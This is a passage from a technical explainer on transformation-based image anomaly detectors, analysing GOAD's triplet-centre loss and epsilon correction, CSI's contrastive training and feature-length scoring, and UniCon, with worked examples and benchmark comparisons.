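The centre cₘ is the average feature vector of the training pictures after transformation m, and Z is a constant. GOAD models each transformation's features as a round Gaussian cloud, and all the clouds have the same width. It has one centre per transformation, unlike Deep SVDD, which has a single centre for all normal data.

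Putting this expression into Bayes' rule cancels Z and gives

P(m | z) = exp(−‖f(z) − cₘ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖f(z) − cⱼ‖²)

With cars as the normal class and GEOM's 72 transformations, the procedure is as follows:

1. Apply all 72 transformations to each training picture.
2. Train the network so that copies with the same transformation have similar features and copies with different transformations have different ones.
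3. Average the features for each transformation to get 72 centres.
4. Apply all 72 transformations to the new picture and measure the squared distance from each copy to every centre.
5. Turn the distances into probabilities and combine the probabilities of the correct transformations into an anomaly score.

Like other transformation classifiers, GOAD avoids the collapse that can occur in Deep SVDD. Salehi and colleagues point out that this depends on the transformed sets overlapping as little as possible.

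### The triplet-centre loss

The network could learn its features by minimising cross-entropy on the probabilities above. Bergman and Hoshen say they got better results with the triplet-centre loss, although they give no figures for the comparison. *Triplet-Center Loss for Multi-View 3D Object Retrieval* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced this loss for searching collections of 3D models, where a query with one chair should return other chairs.

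The triplet-centre loss combines two older losses. The triplet loss requires each example to be closer to another example from its class than to one from a different class, by some margin. It works well on faces, but the number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of examples, and training depends on finding difficult ones. The centre loss pulls each example towards a learned centre for its class. This needs much less computation but does nothing to keep the classes apart. Used alone, it also lets all the features and centres shrink to zero, much the same failure as Deep SVDD's.

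The triplet-centre loss compares each example with centres instead of other examples, so N examples give only N triplets. In GOAD, the loss for a training picture after transformation m is

loss(z) = max(0, ‖f(z) − cₘ‖² + s − min over j ≠ m of ‖f(z) − cⱼ‖²)

The first distance pulls the features towards their own centre, and the second pushes them away from the nearest wrong one. The margin s sets how much closer the right centre has to be. Once the features meet that requirement, the maximum with zero switches the loss off, so training concentrates on copies that the network still confuses. (He and colleagues halve the squared distances, so a margin of 1 in their paper corresponds to 2 in GOAD.)

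The table gives the loss for three copies when the margin is 1.

| Squared distance to own centre | Squared distance to nearest other centre | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 104 | 0 |

The first copy is 4 units closer to its own centre than to any other, so its loss is zero. The second is only 0.5 units closer, which is 0.5 short of the margin, so its loss is 0.5. The third also has zero loss, although it is far from every centre.

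The triplet-centre loss penalises relative distances, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and they think this makes it easier to train than the centre loss. Their gradient shows that, while the loss is positive, training pushes the features in the direction from the nearest wrong centre to the right one. The strength of this push depends on the gap between those two centres, not on how far away the features are. The loss guarantees only that the clusters are distinguishable, although Bergman and Hoshen describe it as producing clusters with little internal variation. A normal picture can have features far from its centre without any penalty.

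(Anyone who codes the loss by hand should also know that the gradient He and colleagues print for the centres has the wrong sign. As printed, it would move each centre away from its own examples.)

### Cross-entropy and the norm penalty

Bergman and Hoshen added two terms to the loss on CIFAR-10 to stabilise training. One is a cross-entropy loss for predicting which transformation was applied, and the other penalises the squared length of the feature vector.

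He and colleagues also combined their loss with cross-entropy. They explain that the centres are unreliable because they start at random positions and then move according to small batches of data, and that cross-entropy guides them to better positions. The gradient suggests another reason. The push on each example is proportional to the gap between two centres, and He and colleagues start all the centres very close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the triplet-centre loss hardly separates anything at first. If all the centres coincided, the loss would stay at s for every example and exert no push. Cross-entropy with its own output layer doesn't depend on those gaps, so it can start separating the transformations immediately. GOAD computes its centres as averages, but they probably start close together too, because an untrained network gives similar features to most inputs.

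The norm penalty discourages the network from meeting the margin just by making its features larger. In the second row of the table, the squared distances are 3 and 3.5. If the network doubles all its features, the centres move with them and every squared distance becomes four times as large, giving 12 and 14. Without the penalty, the loss drops from 0.5 to 0, although the network has learned nothing new about cars.

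### The constant ε

Distances alone do not cure the softmax's overconfidence. The squared distance to a centre expands to

‖f(z) − cₘ‖² = ‖f(z)‖² − 2cₘ·f(z) + ‖cₘ‖²

The term ‖f(z)‖² is the same for every centre, so it cancels when the exponentials are divided by their sum. This leaves exp(2cₘ·f(z) − ‖cₘ‖²), the numerator of an ordinary softmax layer with weights 2cₘ and biases −‖cₘ‖². GOAD's formula so far is therefore a special case of the layer it replaces, and it has the same weakness far from the training data.

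For example, suppose there are four rotations, and a copy has squared distances of 1, 5, 6 and 7 to the four centres, with the correct centre listed first. The probability of the correct rotation is

1 / (1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶) = 0.973

A copy with squared distances of 100, 104, 105 and 106 gets exactly the same probability, because the probability depends only on the differences between the squared distances. It therefore doesn't distinguish the first copy, which looks like a normal picture, from the second, which looks like nothing in the training set.

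Bergman and Hoshen recognised this problem and added a small constant ε to each exponential:

P̃(m | z) = (exp(−‖f(z) − cₘ‖²) + ε) / (Σⱼ exp(−‖f(z) − cⱼ‖²) + Mε)

When a sample is close to a centre, the exponentials are much larger than ε, so adding ε barely changes the probability. As the sample moves far from all the centres, the exponentials approach zero and the probability of every transformation approaches ε/(Mε), or 1/M. The next table shows this transition for ε = 10⁻⁶, keeping the same gaps between the four distances.

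| Squared distances | Correct rotation, without ε | Correct rotation, with ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 6, 7 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| 10, 14, 15, 16 | 0.973 | 0.916 |
| 14, 18, 19, 20 | 0.973 | 0.377 |
| 18, 22, 23, 24 | 0.973 | 0.253 |
| 100, 104, 105, 106 | 0.973 | 0.250 |

The change happens around the squared distance at which the exponential equals ε, which for ε = 10⁻⁶ is −log(10⁻⁶), or 13.8. In effect, ε sets the radius around the centres within which the network's prediction affects the score. A suitable value depends on the scale of the features, which depends on the margin and the norm penalty. Bergman and Hoshen do not give the value they used.

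The constant can only help with anomalies whose features are far from every centre, and nothing in the training puts them there. If the network relies on the sky to tell which way up a car is, the features of a rotated horse image may lie close to the correct centre. GOAD will then treat the horse as normal, as GEOM would.

### From probabilities to an anomaly score

The final score adds up the negative logs for the M copies of the new picture x:

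anomaly score(x) = −Σₘ log P̃(m | T(x, m))

T(x, m) is the picture after transformation m. As in GEOM's Dirichlet score, adding the logs treats the copies as independent.

If all four copies of a picture resemble the first row of the table, the score is 4 × 0.027, or 0.11. If they all resemble the last row, it is 4 × log 4, or 5.55, but without ε it would also be 0.11. A copy close to a wrong centre raises the score more than a copy far from every centre. For example, a copy with a squared distance of 1 to a wrong centre and 20 to each of the others, including its own, adds 12.8, while a copy far from every centre adds only 1.39.

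This score adds up the probabilities of naming the correct transformation, the quantity Bergman and Hoshen criticised in GEOM, although they present it as the negative log of the probability that x is normal. Under their Gaussian model, the probability that a copy belongs to its set depends only on the distance to its own centre. Adding up those distances would give a score much like Deep SVDD's, with M centres instead of one. That score might not work well after training with the triplet-centre loss, which lets normal pictures stay far from their centres. GOAD's score is better understood as a transformation classifier's score with a correction for inputs far from all the clusters.

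### Results on images

Bergman and Hoshen tested GOAD on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with GEOM's architecture, settings and transformations. (On tables, they used random affine transformations, which multiply the input by a random matrix, but these did poorly on images.)

| Dataset | GEOM, no Dirichlet step, AUROC (%) | GEOM, full method, AUROC (%) | GOAD, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 88.2 |
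| Fashion-MNIST | 79.8 | 93.5 | 94.1 |

Bergman and Hoshen argue that the fair comparison is with GEOM without its Dirichlet step, because GOAD has no such step either. GOAD scores 6.6 and 14.3 points higher in that comparison. For someone choosing a detector, the relevant comparison is with the full version of GEOM, and there the gains are only 2.2 and 0.6 points. GOAD does achieve them without fitting 72 Dirichlet distributions.

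About three quarters of GOAD's gain over full GEOM on CIFAR-10 comes from three classes. Frogs rose from 83.4% to 90.0%, cats from 72.4% to 77.7% and birds from 78.1% to 83.3%. Deer and dogs did not change, and cars gained one point. The GOAD paper's Fashion-MNIST table gives 92.8% for Deep SVDD, but this appears to be a labelling error, since Golan and El-Yaniv reported that figure for a one-class SVM on raw pixels.

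The margin s made little difference to GOAD's average on CIFAR-10, which was 88.2% with s = 0.1 and 88.1% with s = 1, although the score for birds was 1.5 points higher with the smaller margin and the score for frogs was 0.9 points higher with the larger one. Bergman and Hoshen recommend starting with 1 and warn that a very small margin can make training unstable. Their main CIFAR-10 result nevertheless used 0.1, as does the command they provide with their code for reproducing it.

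This insensitivity to the margin s makes s easier to choose, but it doesn't show that the triplet-centre loss is useful. A network can rescale its features, so a larger margin is partly just a change of units. For example, multiplying every feature by √10 turns a lead of 0.1 in squared distance into a lead of 1.

### Does scoring by distance help?

Comparing GOAD with GEOM can't answer this question, because GOAD also uses a different training loss, adds ε, and sums log-probabilities where GEOM's simple score averages probabilities. Any of these changes could account for the gain.

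The strongest evidence against GOAD comes from Tack and colleagues, who retrained three detectors on CIFAR-10, each with a ResNet-18. The published figures come from various Wide Residual Networks.

| Detector | Published AUROC (%) | AUROC with ResNet-18 (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | 83.3 | 88.4 | +5.1 |
| Rotation and shift prediction | 90.1 | 89.8 | −0.3 |
| GOAD | 88.2 | 85.1 | −3.1 |

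GOAD was 4.9 points ahead of plain rotation prediction in the published figures but 3.3 points behind it on the shared network, where it scored lower on nine of the ten classes. The largest deficit was on cats (72.0% against 80.8%). GOAD also trailed rotation prediction on CIFAR-100, averaging 74.5% against 77.7% and scoring lower on 18 of the 20 superclasses.

When the normal data covered all of CIFAR-10 without labels, GOAD scored slightly higher than rotation prediction on four of the seven sets of anomalies, but lower than the detector with rotations and shifts on all seven. With ImageNet-30 as the normal data, GOAD scored lower than both on all eight sets.

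These results don't isolate the triplet-centre loss either, because the detectors differ in their transformations as well as their losses. GOAD may also have been poorly tuned, since Tack and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method, and a loss with a margin and two extra terms is harder to tune well than plain cross-entropy. Still, changing the network moved GOAD's score by more than its published advantage over GEOM. The published figures may themselves come from different networks. Tack and colleagues list a deeper and wider network for GEOM than for GOAD, whereas Bergman and Hoshen say they used GEOM's architecture. Either way, a lead of 2.2 points is too small to credit to the loss when the choice of network can reverse the order of the detectors.

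Yoon, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat*, tested the distance formula more directly, though only on tabular data. They rebuilt GOAD with an ordinary softmax layer and concluded that the distances were "not necessary". This is unsurprising given the algebra above, since an ordinary layer can represent everything that GOAD's formula can when ε is omitted. They also found the ordinary layer easier to train, because it doesn't require alternating between updating the network and updating the centres.

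However, their evidence is weaker than their conclusion. Their version came within three points of GOAD on three of the four datasets, measured by F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On the fourth, KDD-Rev, where the anomalies are attacks on a computer network, it scored 95.0% compared with GOAD's 98.9%. They also changed the scoring method. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features for each transformation and took the highest normality score, instead of adding up log-probabilities. The drop on KDD-Rev could come from either change, and a better scoring method could have hidden a drop on the other three datasets.

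Bergman and Hoshen's comparison of GOAD with a softmax classifier agrees with this fairly well. GOAD did better on both image datasets and on KDD-Rev, and about equally well on the two small medical datasets. The softmax classifier did better on KDD, which reverses the roles of attacks and normal traffic, with an F1 score of 99% compared with 98.4% for GOAD. Both groups therefore found an advantage for the original GOAD on KDD-Rev and little difference on the other tabular datasets. The two comparisons differ mainly on images, on which Yoon and colleagues did not test the change.

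The contribution of the triplet-centre loss is particularly hard to judge because GOAD always trains with cross-entropy as well. In a widely available version for tabular data, Xu's *Source code for deepod.models.tabular.goad*, cross-entropy has a weight of 1 and the triplet-centre loss has a weight of 0.1. The cross-entropy term has its own output layer, which the detector ignores when it scores new data. This version therefore trains mostly as an ordinary transformation classifier but scores new data by distance.

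The small margin used on CIFAR-10, s = 0.1, also suggests that cross-entropy helps separate the clusters. With this margin, the triplet-centre loss becomes zero once the correct transformation is e^0.1, or about 1.1, times as probable as the most probable alternative. That requirement is unlikely to produce well-separated clusters on its own.

Bergman and Hoshen report no experiment without ε. Xu's code sets it to zero by default and uses it differently, as a lower limit on the squared distances. Raising it would change the scores of inputs very close to a centre, but the copy with distances of 100, 104, 105 and 106 would still get a probability of 0.973. So this version lacks the correction for distant inputs, the one part of GOAD's formula that an ordinary softmax layer can't reproduce. Xu describes the code as only partly adapted from the original, so it may not match what Bergman and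 Hoshen ran.

A fairly small experiment could settle most of this by training the same network on the same transformations with and without the triplet-centre term, then scoring each version with and without ε. None of these papers includes it. For a new image detector, it therefore makes sense to start with cross-entropy alone and sum the log-probabilities, and to keep the triplet-centre loss only if it improves results on the network in use.

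## Contrasting each image with its rotated copies: CSI

CSI, short for "contrasting shifted instances", also rotates every picture, but it trains the network mainly by contrastive learning, which compares pictures with each other. Contrastive learning had recently overtaken rotation prediction as a way to learn features without labels. On one-class CIFAR-10, CSI reached a mean AUROC of 94.3%, up from 90.1% for the best earlier detector.

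### Contrastive learning and SimCLR

Contrastive learning alters every picture twice at random, which gives two views of it. The network learns to give similar features to two views of the same picture and different features to views of different pictures. CSI builds on a version called SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, train as follows:

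1. Take a batch of N pictures and make two views of each. A view is a random crop, resized to the original size, with random changes of colour and sometimes a mirror flip or blur.
2. Run each of the 2N views through an encoder f, a standard image network, to get a list of features h.
3. Run h through a small extra network g, the projection head, to get a second list of features z.
4. Compute the loss on z and update both networks.

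If views i and j come from the same picture, the loss for i is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

sim is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two feature vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The sum runs over every view except i, which includes the partner j and 2(N − 1) views of different pictures, called negatives. The temperature τ is positive, and lowering it makes the loss depend more on the most similar negatives. The formula is the cross-entropy for picking out the partner from all the other views, and SimCLR averages it over the whole batch.

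For example, in a batch of three cars with τ = 0.5, suppose a view has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.3 to each of the four negatives. The network then gives the partner a probability of 0.45, and the loss is 0.79. If one negative also had a similarity of 0.9, the loss would rise to 1.07, and that negative would account for more than half of the push away from the negatives.

The random alterations determine what the network learns. Two crops of one photograph usually share colours, so a network could match them by colour alone. Chen and colleagues change the colours to prevent this. The crops matter even more for anomaly detection. When Tack and colleagues used SimCLR as a detector on CIFAR-10, removing the crops lowered its AUROC from 87.9% to 55.7%.

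SimCLR's features were much better for recognising objects than those from rotation prediction. With the network frozen, a simple classifier on top of SimCLR's features correctly classified 69.3% of ImageNet pictures. The figure for rotation prediction was 55.4%, even though its network was more than three times as large.

After training, SimCLR discards the projection head and keeps h, because z loses information about whatever the random alterations change. Chen and colleagues showed this by adding rotation to the alterations and then training a small network to predict the rotation from h or from z. It was right 67.6% of the time from h but only 25.6% from z, and guessing would give 25%. A network that learns to match a car with its upside-down copy therefore learns to ignore the car's orientation, which GEOM and its relatives rely on.

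### Why a single class is an awkward case

In a one-class problem, all of SimCLR's negatives are other normal images. If the normal class is cars, SimCLR pushes the representations of different cars apart, whereas Deep SVDD pulls them toward a single point.

Sohn and colleagues describe two problems with this. Pictures of the same class repel each other, and with many negatives, the loss favours features that spread evenly over the sphere of possible directions. If cars cover the whole sphere, any horse will have a car close by, so distance to the nearest car barely helps to tell them apart. Their measurements support this. The features z spread more evenly as batches got larger, and a one-class SVM fitted to them did only slightly better than chance. A batch size of 32 worked best, whereas Chen and colleagues used batches of thousands.

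This seems to conflict with the 87.9% that Tack and colleagues got from ordinary SimCLR using z and batches of 512. A likely reason is that Sohn and colleagues scaled every feature vector to length 1 before scoring, while Tack and colleagues also used the vector's length, which can expose an anomaly even if its vector points in nearly the same direction as a car's.

### Rotated copies as different pictures

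CSI rotates each picture by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees before making the views, then treats the four copies as four different pictures. Two views of an upright car still attract, but an upright view and an upside-down view of the same car repel. Tack and colleagues call rotation a shifting transformation here, meaning that its output no longer looks like normal data. (They chose it because ordinary SimCLR found rotated pictures easier to tell from normal ones than pictures altered in other ways.)

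If B is a batch of original pictures and B_S is the same batch after rotation S, the contrastive part of the loss is SimCLR's loss on all four rotated batches together:

L_con = L_SimCLR(B₀ ∪ B₉₀ ∪ B₁₈₀ ∪ B₂₇₀)

CSI also adds a linear layer to the encoder, the rotation head, which names the rotation of each view. Its loss L_cls is the usual cross-entropy, averaged over all views. The full loss is

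L_CSI = L_con + λ L_cls

with λ = 1 in all the experiments.

CSI changes SimCLR's task considerably because rotated images make up most of the negatives. Tack and colleagues used batches of 512 images for both methods, which in CSI means 128 originals at four rotations. Each image gives two views, so each view has 1,022 negatives. In ordinary SimCLR with cars as the normal class, all of these negatives show upright cars. In CSI, an upright view has 254 upright negatives and 768 rotated ones. Only six of the 768 show the same car, so most of the contrast is between upright cars in general and rotated cars in general.

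Whether training pulls an image's rotated copies together or pushes them apart makes a large difference. When Tack and colleagues added rotation to SimCLR's usual augmentations, which trained the model to represent rotated views of a car similarly, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.9% to 76.5%. When they instead trained the model to separate the rotated copies and added the rotation head, AUROC rose to 94.3%.

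There are two explanations for the improvement. Tack and colleagues treat the rotated copies as stand-in anomalies, which is also one of the explanations for why rotation prediction works. Sohn and colleagues, who developed the same contrastive loss independently, argue that the rotated copies take up part of the sphere and crowd the upright ones into a smaller region.

An experiment with mirror images supports the second explanation. A mirrored car still looks like a normal car, so it is a poor stand-in for an anomaly. Yet when Sohn and colleagues treated mirror images as different pictures, without any rotations, they got 90.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.0% for ordinary contrastive learning. But rotations helped more than mirroring, so both explanations may be partly right.

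CSI's advantage over SimCLR seems specific to anomaly detection. Tack and colleagues trained both methods on all ten CIFAR-10 classes without labels, then fitted a simple classifier to the features. The classifier was 90.5% accurate with SimCLR's features and 90.2% accurate with CSI's.

### The score

CSI's normality score has a contrastive part and a rotation part. The contrastive part starts from

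s_con(x) = maxₘ sim(z(xₘ), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖

where the maximum is over the training pictures xₘ. This is the cosine similarity to the nearest training picture multiplied by the length of the new picture's feature vector. Unlike SimCLR, CSI keeps the projection head and takes z from it.

The detector computes this for all four rotations of the new picture, each time comparing it with training pictures at the same rotation. It then adds up the results:

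contrastive part = Σ_S a_S · s_con(S(x))

The balancing weight a_S is 1 divided by the average feature length of the training pictures at rotation S. Without it, a rotation that produced long features would dominate the sum.

The rotation part is

rotation part = Σ_S b_S · W_S · f(S(x))

where W_S is the rotation head's weight vector for rotation S, so W_S · f(S(x)) is the head's raw output for the correct rotation. The weight b_S again divides by the average over the training pictures. The final score is the sum of the two parts. For a typical training picture, each part comes to about 4, or 1 per rotation.

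Suppose the average feature length for upright cars is 10. A new car with a similarity of 0.95 and a length of 9.8 adds 0.93 to the contrastive part. A horse with a similarity of 0.80 and a length of 7 adds 0.56. The gap is 0.37, compared with 0.15 from similarity alone.

The rotation part of CSI's score uses the logits rather than the softmax probabilities, so it is also higher for images with long feature vectors. An unfamiliar image with a long feature vector could pass as normal, as it can in GEOM, so CSI depends on anomalies having short feature vectors.

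### Why feature length carries information

It seems odd that length matters, since the contrastive loss uses only the direction of z. Tack and colleagues suspect that making features longer is an easy way for the network to make two views more similar. Scaling two vectors does not change the angle between them, but the angle shrinks if both get longer while the distance between their tips stays the same. For example, if the tips are 1 apart, two vectors of length 2 form an angle of 29 degrees, and two vectors of length 10 form an angle of 6 degrees.

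*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise explanation. The loss ignores the length of a feature vector, so moving the vector along its own direction doesn't change the loss, and the gradient must be at right angles to the vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step of size s at right angles to a vector of length r gives a new length of √(r² + s²), which is greater than r. Every update therefore makes the vector slightly longer. The kinds of picture that appear often in training get the most updates, while an anomaly gets none of its own.

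The proof assumes each feature vector can move independently, but in a network all the vectors depend on the same weights. Draganov and colleagues found that this dependence can even make features shrink during training, and the usual penalty on large weights shrinks them too. Detection depends on familiar pictures having longer features than unfamiliar ones, and the experiments support this. In a simulation with four classes of unequal frequency, the most common classes ended up with the longest features. For SimCLR networks trained on CIFAR-10, features were slightly shorter on CIFAR-10's test pictures than on its training pictures, and much shorter on CIFAR-100 pictures. The same pattern appeared when the datasets were swapped.

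Features are also shorter for normal pictures that are hard to recognise. Draganov and colleagues compared feature length with the labels that about 50 people had given each CIFAR-10 test picture, and found that people disagreed more about the pictures with shorter features. A detector that uses length is therefore likely to reject some blurred or oddly framed cars.

In CSI, length turned out to be more useful than similarity. Tack and colleagues tested the contrastive part of the score with each factor removed:

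| Contrastive part uses | CIFAR-10, AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100, 20 superclasses (%) | ImageNet-30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 90.1 | 86.6 | 83.2 |
| Length only | 92.7 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Both | 93.3 | 88.8 | 89.3 |

Using length alone costs about one point at most, and the detector then doesn't need to store or search any training features.

### What it costs to run

Training CSI takes a lot of computation. It makes 1,000 passes over the data with eight views of each picture per pass, so the network processes about 8,000 versions of every training picture. GEOM makes three passes over 72 copies of each picture, for a total of 216.

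Testing also takes a lot of computation, because CSI averages its score over random crops and colour changes of the new picture. With 4 samples per picture, it reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% on CIFAR-100. Using 40 samples raised these to 94.1% and 89.5%, but took ten times as much computation. Fixing the crop size at 54% of the picture, the middle of the range used in training, added up to 0.2 points with no extra computation, probably because very small crops often miss the object.

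The search for the nearest training picture is easier to speed up. Tack and colleagues grouped the training features into clusters and kept only the cluster centres. For each rotation, they kept one centre per 100 training pictures, or 50 for a CIFAR-10 class. AUROC fell by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on ImageNet-30.

### Results on the same network

The detectors that Tack and colleagues retrained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 use the same ResNet-18 as CSI. For ImageNet-30, the earlier detectors' figures are the ones Hendrycks and colleagues published.

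| Detector | CIFAR-10, AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100, 20 superclasses (%) | ImageNet-30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOAD | 85.1 | 74.5 | – |
| Rotation prediction | 88.4 | 77.7 | 65.3 |
| Rotation and shift prediction | 89.8 | 79.8 | 77.9 |
| The same, with self-attention and resize detection | – | – | 85.7 |
| CSI | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.6 |

CSI beat the best earlier detector by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10, 9.8 on CIFAR-100 and 5.9 on ImageNet-30. These margins are much larger than GOAD's over GEOM, and a difference between networks can't explain the two CIFAR gains. CSI also did better on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and all 20 CIFAR-100 superclasses, and it stayed ahead on both datasets with only 4 samples per test picture. The largest gains on CIFAR-10 were on classes where rotation prediction had been weak, such as aeroplanes, where the score rose from 80.4% to 89.9%.

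The remaining errors depend heavily on which class is normal. A detector trained on cars separated them from trucks with an AUROC of 95.0%, but one trained on trucks separated them from cars with only 72.3%. The car detector scored 99.3% against aeroplanes, while the aeroplane detector scored 74.1% against cars. The hardest pair was cats as the normal class with dogs as the anomaly, at 67.0%, and averaging over nine kinds of anomaly obscures all of these low scores.

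CSI also works when the normal data contain several classes. Trained on all of CIFAR-10 without labels, it separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 89.2%, compared with 82.3% for rotation and shift prediction. An ordinary classifier trained with the labels reached 85.8% when its highest class probability was used as the score. A labelled version of CSI trains the network to give similar representations to views that share both a class and a rotation. With its predictions averaged over the four rotations, this version reached an AUROC of 92.2%. Its classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.1%, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary classifier.

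### Which parts of CSI matter

Tack and colleagues removed parts of the loss and then parts of the score. The table gives mean AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10.

| Training loss | Score | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Similarity × length | 87.9 |
| SimCLR with rotated copies as negatives | Contrastive part | 91.6 |
| Rotation head only | Rotation part | 88.6 |
| Full CSI loss | Both parts | 94.3 |
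| Full CSI loss | Similarity × length, one unrotated sample | 91.3 |
| Full CSI loss | Contrastive part | 93.3 |
| Full CSI loss | Rotation part | 93.8 |

The rotation head alone gave 88.6%, about the same as the retrained rotation predictor (88.4%), so CSI's lead must come mostly from contrastive training. Each task also improves the features that the other one uses. Adding the contrastive loss to the rotation loss raised the result from the rotation part of the score by 5.2 points, to 93.8%, and adding the rotation loss to the contrastive loss raised the result from the contrastive part by 1.7 points.

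The choice of score matters much less once the network has trained on both tasks. The rotation part alone performs within half a point of the full score and needs no stored training features. This makes CSI closer to GEOM than it first appears, since a detector with good enough features can reach 93.8% by scoring images only on how strongly the network recognises their rotations.

### Learning features first and scoring them later

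Sohn and colleagues completely separate learning features from detecting anomalies. In the first stage, they train a ResNet-18 with a projection head, using either rotation prediction or a contrastive loss. They then discard the head, keep the encoder's features and scale them to length 1. In the second stage, they fit a simple one-class model to the features of the normal images, either a one-class SVM or a kernel density estimate, which gives the density score they compared with rotation probabilities. Neither model needs labels or further training of the network.

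The squared distance between two feature vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2 sim, so the density estimate depends on the same cosine similarities as CSI's score. The density estimate uses all the training pictures instead of only the nearest one. A larger difference is that scaling the vectors to length 1 removes their original length, which is the more useful factor in CSI's score.

Sohn and colleagues don't score with the rotation classifier itself because its output can miss anomalies, such as glasses, that the features reveal. The density estimate also did better than the rotation probabilities on MVTec, 83.5% to 71.0%. MVTec is a set of photographs of manufactured objects and materials in which the anomalies are defects such as scratches.

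CSI's rotation part scores 93.8% on CIFAR-10, which shows that this criticism does not apply to every rotation head. CSI's head shares its encoder with a contrastive loss, and the score uses the head's raw outputs instead of probabilities. But the anomalies in CIFAR-10 are whole objects of a different kind, so the result doesn't show that CSI's rotation part could detect scratches or glasses.

The next table compares three ways of learning the features. All three use a projection head during training and a density estimate for scoring. In the face dataset, glasses are the anomaly.

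| How the network learned its features | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Fashion-MNIST (%) | CatsVsDogs (%) | Faces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | 91.3 | 84.1 | 95.8 | 86.4 | 69.5 |
| Contrastive | 89.0 | 82.4 | 93.6 | 87.7 | 84.6 |
| Contrastive, rotated copies as negatives | 92.4 | 86.5 | 94.5 | 89.6 | 85.6 |

Treating rotated copies as negatives improved contrastive learning on every dataset. The case for contrastive training is clearest on faces, but its extra complexity is not always justified. Rotation prediction was still the best choice for Fashion-MNIST, and on MVTec it scored 86.3%, compared with 86.5% for the contrastive method.

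The two-stage method of Sohn and colleagues reached 93.7% on CIFAR-10 when it used mirror images as well as rotations. This is 0.6 points below CSI, but the method runs the network only once per test picture. With only 4 samples per picture, CSI scored 92.2%, so the two-stage method looks like the better choice for a similar amount of computation, although the two groups trained their networks differently.

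### UniCon

In CSI, upright cars still repel each other. *Unilaterally Aggregated Contrastive Learning with Hierarchical Augmentation for Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) removed this repulsion. In its method, UniCon, all upright pictures in a batch attract one another and repel every rotated picture. Each rotated picture attracts only its own second view, so the rotated pictures spread out while the upright ones gather. Deep SVDD has a similar aim, but in UniCon the features can't all collapse to one point because the rotated pictures have to stay apart.

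The full method, UniCon-HA, also gives less weight to views that differ from most of the other normal views, since a random crop of a car may contain only road. It applies the loss at several depths of the network, with mild alterations for the early layers and stronger ones for the later layers. It scores a picture by its cosine similarity to the nearest training picture, averaged over altered copies, without using feature length or a rotation head.

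UniCon-HA reached 95.4% on CIFAR-10, 92.4% on CIFAR-100 and 93.2% on ImageNet-30, which is 1.1, 2.8 and 1.6 points above CSI. It used the same type of network but trained for 2,048 passes instead of 1,000, so part of the gain may come from longer training. The experiments within the paper are better evidence for the method itself:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Without a rotation head, AUROC (%) | With a rotation head (%) |
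|---|---|---|
| Every picture repels every other | 92.4 | 94.3 |
| Normal pictures attract each other | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| The same, at three depths of the network | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| The same, with less weight on unusual views | 95.4 | 95.3 |

The rotation head adds 1.9 points when the loss pushes normal images apart and nothing when it pulls them together. This suggests that the head helps CSI mainly by keeping upright images together, and that predicting the rotation is unnecessary if the loss does this directly.

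UniCon also benefits from outlier exposure. Adding web images as extra outliers raised its CIFAR-10 result to 96.9%. Tack and colleagues had tried something similar with CSI and found that it made the results worse. They attributed this to CSI having to separate the outliers from one another, but UniCon does this too, so it is probably not the whole reason. Wang and colleagues (2023) attribute UniCon's improvement to the attraction between normal images.

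Both methods still treat every rotated copy as abnormal, which is wrong for a picture with no clear upright orientation, such as a bird photographed from below against the sky. *Rotation Has Two Sides* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) identified such pictures automatically and stopped pushing their rotated copies away. This raised CSI from 94.3% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10, and a basic version of UniCon from 94.8% to 95.4%.

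## Choosing transformations the normal data do not already contain

A transformation is useful only if the network can tell from a transformed normal picture which transformation produced it. A rotation-based detector therefore learns little from a dataset made up mostly of pictures like the bird against the sky.

### The limit set by symmetry

Let pₘ(z) be the density of picture z among normal pictures after rotation m. If all four rotations are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the correct probability of each one proportional to its density. If the normal class looks the same after any quarter-turn, the four densities are equal and each probability is 1/4. Even the best classifier then has a loss of 1.39, the same as a network that ignores its input. (A large network may get a lower loss on the training pictures by memorising them, but this doesn't help with new ones.)

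Playing cards are a milder case. Most look the same after a half-turn, so p₀ = p₁₈₀ and p₉₀ = p₂₇₀, but an upright card is easy to tell from a sideways one. The best classifier gives probability 1/2 to each of the two rotations that fit and zero to the other two, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

Whether a classifier can predict a transformation depends on the normal class as a whole, rather than on single images. Each car in an aerial photograph points in a definite direction, but if cars point in all directions equally often, a rotated photograph looks like any other normal photograph. The best classifier then assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of the four rotations.

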